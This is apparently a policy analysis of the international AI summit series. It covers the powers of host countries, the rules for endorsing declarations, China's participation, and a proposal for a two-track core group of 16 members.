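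The host's choices of date and level for the meeting are less conspicuous. India held its summit over Chinese New Year, and China sent a vice-minister. The timing may explain the modest delegation, but other explanations are at least as good. A host can ask for someone more senior, but no rule supports the request. Velasco and colleagues point out that the G20 and APEC have clear expectations about heads of state attending and about the make-up of delegations. The AI summits have none, so China could send a vice-premier to Paris and a vice-minister to New Delhi a year later without breaking any convention. A guest can also send a junior official out of protest or indifference without having to say which.

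### Theme, text and signatures

France probably made the fullest use of a host's power over a summit's theme. A member of the summit's steering committee, writing in Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, describes regular consultations with working groups and open calls for ideas across five themes, but says the French government itself "chose to move away from the safety focus" of the two earlier summits.

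The ministers in Seoul had expected to discuss thresholds for severe risks at the summit in France, but they could not require France to put them on the agenda. A host can therefore largely set the agenda of its own summit but has almost no power over whether later hosts follow it.

A host that controls the draft can remove whatever an important guest might refuse. India took this furthest, publishing a declaration on AI that did not mention governance, safety or risk, and both the United States and China endorsed it. But before the summit in A Coruña, the drafters removed three things from the previous text that China might have disliked, and China still declined. Deleting text helps only if the host has correctly guessed the guest's objection and the guest has no others.

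The rule for endorsing a summit declaration may matter more than the declaration's wording. A declaration does not need consensus, so France could publish its statement without the endorsement of the United States and Britain.

Under this rule, neither a rival nor an ally has a veto. But an ally can still do damage by refusing to sign, as France found, and perhaps more than a rival can, because a rival's refusal surprises few people.

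A host can get pledges from companies even when their government is reluctant. In Seoul, Zhipu signed although the Chinese government endorsed nothing. But the host has no influence after a company signs, and Zhipu missed its deadline without penalty.

### After the summit

A host's only power beyond its own summit is a say in who hosts next, and it shares that power with others. Switzerland announced in June 2025 that it intended to host, but it needed India's agreement, which came eight months later in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, and Swiss officials have said that Japan is also interested in hosting, according to the Global Network Initiative. The order matters for China because each host decides whether to invite it, and to which parts of the summit. Japan reportedly objected to China's invitation to Bletchley Park, so it might design a rather different summit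 from the Emirates'.

An outgoing host can help pick its successor but cannot give it instructions. The Swiss officials also said they wanted to help establish continuity for the series' outcomes. That is encouraging for India and its voluntary initiatives, but whether to carry them forward remains a Swiss decision.

The most important limit on a host is that a guest can endorse a text and then do nothing. A host has most of its influence in the weeks before a summit, when governments want a good seat, a speaking slot or favourable wording. By the time anyone could check whether the Bletchley Declaration had led China to change a policy, the declaration was no longer news and another country was preparing a summit on a different theme. Britain could have complained, but the only later summit where it had invitations to offer or withhold was Seoul, which it co-hosted.

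### Four ways to choose the guests

Velasco and colleagues wrote their briefing in January 2025 partly to fix this lack of continuity. One of the main authors, Henry de Zoete, had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley Park as the prime minister's adviser on AI, and organisers of the earlier summits came to their workshop. The briefing sets out four ways of selecting participants and recommends combining two of them. The table adds what each would mean for China.

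| Option | How it works | Main cost | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-driven selection | The host decides, perhaps after consulting the previous and next hosts | Guests change from year to year, and the host may seem to favour its friends | Depends on each host |
| Curated membership | Countries that meet agreed criteria become members | A few powerful countries may dominate, and the criteria are hard to agree | A seat, if the criteria measure AI capability |
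| Core group with guests | Permanent members attend every time, and the host invites others | Friction between members and guests | Depends on who is in the core |
| Universal participation | Every country may attend | Slow decisions, a sprawling agenda and weaker texts | A seat by right |

At present the host chooses the guests, which is quick and lets it match them to the subject. Consulting the previous and next hosts would make the list more predictable, but it would also give two more governments a chance to object to inviting China. Switzerland, for instance, would have to hear from India, the previous host, and the United Arab Emirates, the next one, before settling its guest list.

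Curated membership replaces the host's judgement with criteria such as a country's AI industry, its regulations or the computing power it uses. The briefing lists this idea with a question mark. It would clearly help a host in Britain's position. Rishi Sunak had to defend inviting China as his own decision, whereas a host with published criteria could say that China had met them.

Governments writing criteria for admission would still argue about China, though in more technical language, because everyone would know in advance which countries each criterion would let in. A test based on having leading AI companies would admit China and exclude most of the world. A test based on having independent regulators or respecting human rights might do the reverse.

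Poorer countries have the most to lose from a capability test. Okolo and Raji (2026) warn in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that influential frameworks are already gaining momentum without most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, and that this could widen existing inequalities. Money, talent and computing power are concentrated in a few countries, so a group open only to countries that pass the test would give those already leading in AI more control over the rules as well.

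Universal participation would solve that problem but largely duplicate the UN's Global Dialogue, where China already has a seat. It would also remove the reason for a separate summit series, which is that a smaller group may be able to agree on something.

### China in the core group

The briefing proposes two tracks. In Track 1, a core group would deal with the most advanced AI systems, including risks that cross borders. In Track 2, a much wider set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public. Leading AI companies would join the core group, at least as observers. The host would set the agenda for Track 2 and have the final say over what its summit produced, but any political declaration would concentrate on Track 1.

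Velasco and colleagues suggest a possible core of 16: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States.

At Bletchley Park, China joined the broad discussion but not the small one. Under the proposal, it would have a permanent place in the small one, and no host could exclude it after the first day. It would also help plan the agenda several years ahead, attend technical meetings between summits, vote on future hosts, and be able to bid to host a summit itself.

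China's influence would still have limits. Twelve of the 16 are the United States, its treaty allies and the EU, so they could choose every host by simple majority, even if China objected. Beijing might decide that a permanent seat was worth less than it had seemed, because China would always be in the minority. The allies would probably take their most sensitive discussions to the G7 or the network of testing institutes. Track 1 would then be better for agreeing on incident reports or shared terms than for comparing what each government had learned about the other side's models.

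The list also omits 13 of the participants at Bletchley Park, including every African and Latin American country that attended. Switzerland, which is holding the next summit, is among the 13. Since only core members could bid to host, it would not have been eligible, even though the briefing recommends neutral venues.

The briefing also favours a small permanent team over a full secretariat to run the series between summits. It warns that housing a secretariat in an existing organisation can damage trust, and gives the example of the OECD, to which China does not belong.

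According to the briefing, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every recommendation. Still, researchers from Tsinghua University and other Chinese organisations, and Google DeepMind staff, put their names to it, and it places China in the core.

Governments have adopted little of what Velasco and colleagues proposed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, described the summits as having become a more structured, recurring process. But Velasco and colleagues were more critical in a July 2026 update. They had wanted hosts to have two years' notice, and governments had come close by naming hosts through 2028. The series still relied, however, on informal structures, an improvised secretariat and whatever agenda the host preferred. Velasco and colleagues again argued for two tracks because they worried that a larger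 public event would crowd out work on frontier AI.

### Would leaders still come?

The original briefing itself contains the best argument against fixed rules. A prime minister or president puts effort into a summit because it can serve the country's interests, industries and political priorities. The leader's involvement makes the event prestigious, and the leader's negotiators can use that prestige to get commitments from other governments, which do not want to arrive with nothing to announce. If a committee fixed the guests and the agenda years in advance, the host's leader might leave the summit to a junior minister, and other leaders would do the same.

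Leaders also have plenty of other meetings to attend, so they would skip a dull AI summit. Brookings counted several large meetings on AI within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, including a G7 summit in Évian where the heads of frontier AI companies joined the leaders.

But the argument has a gap, which Velasco and colleagues partly concede. The early summits may have succeeded because the British and French leaders were determined to make them work, not because there were no rules. The G20 has had a nearly fixed membership for decades, yet presidents and prime ministers still usually attend, although Xi Jinping skipped the 2023 summit in New Delhi and sent the premier.

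The objection is much stronger against a fixed agenda than against a fixed core of members. France would have had little reason to spend political effort on a summit if Seoul had already chosen risk thresholds as its topic. But it could have held much the same summit on investment and public interest AI with 16 permanent members attending, since it had invited nearly everyone.

Informal groups do not necessarily become more formal. English football clubs did, as *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) describes. They met informally in the 1860s to agree on common rules, but needed a proper association once they kept arguing. Other informal groups work only as long as nobody tries to formalise them, and some governments support an informal body to prevent a formal one.

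That last possibility is the practical obstacle to the two-track plan. The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration because it was voluntary and created no authority over American AI. It would probably see a standing committee with a Chinese member as the beginning of the global governance it has promised to reject. A core group founded under the present administration could easily start with China but without the United States, the opposite of the problem Britain faced in 2023.
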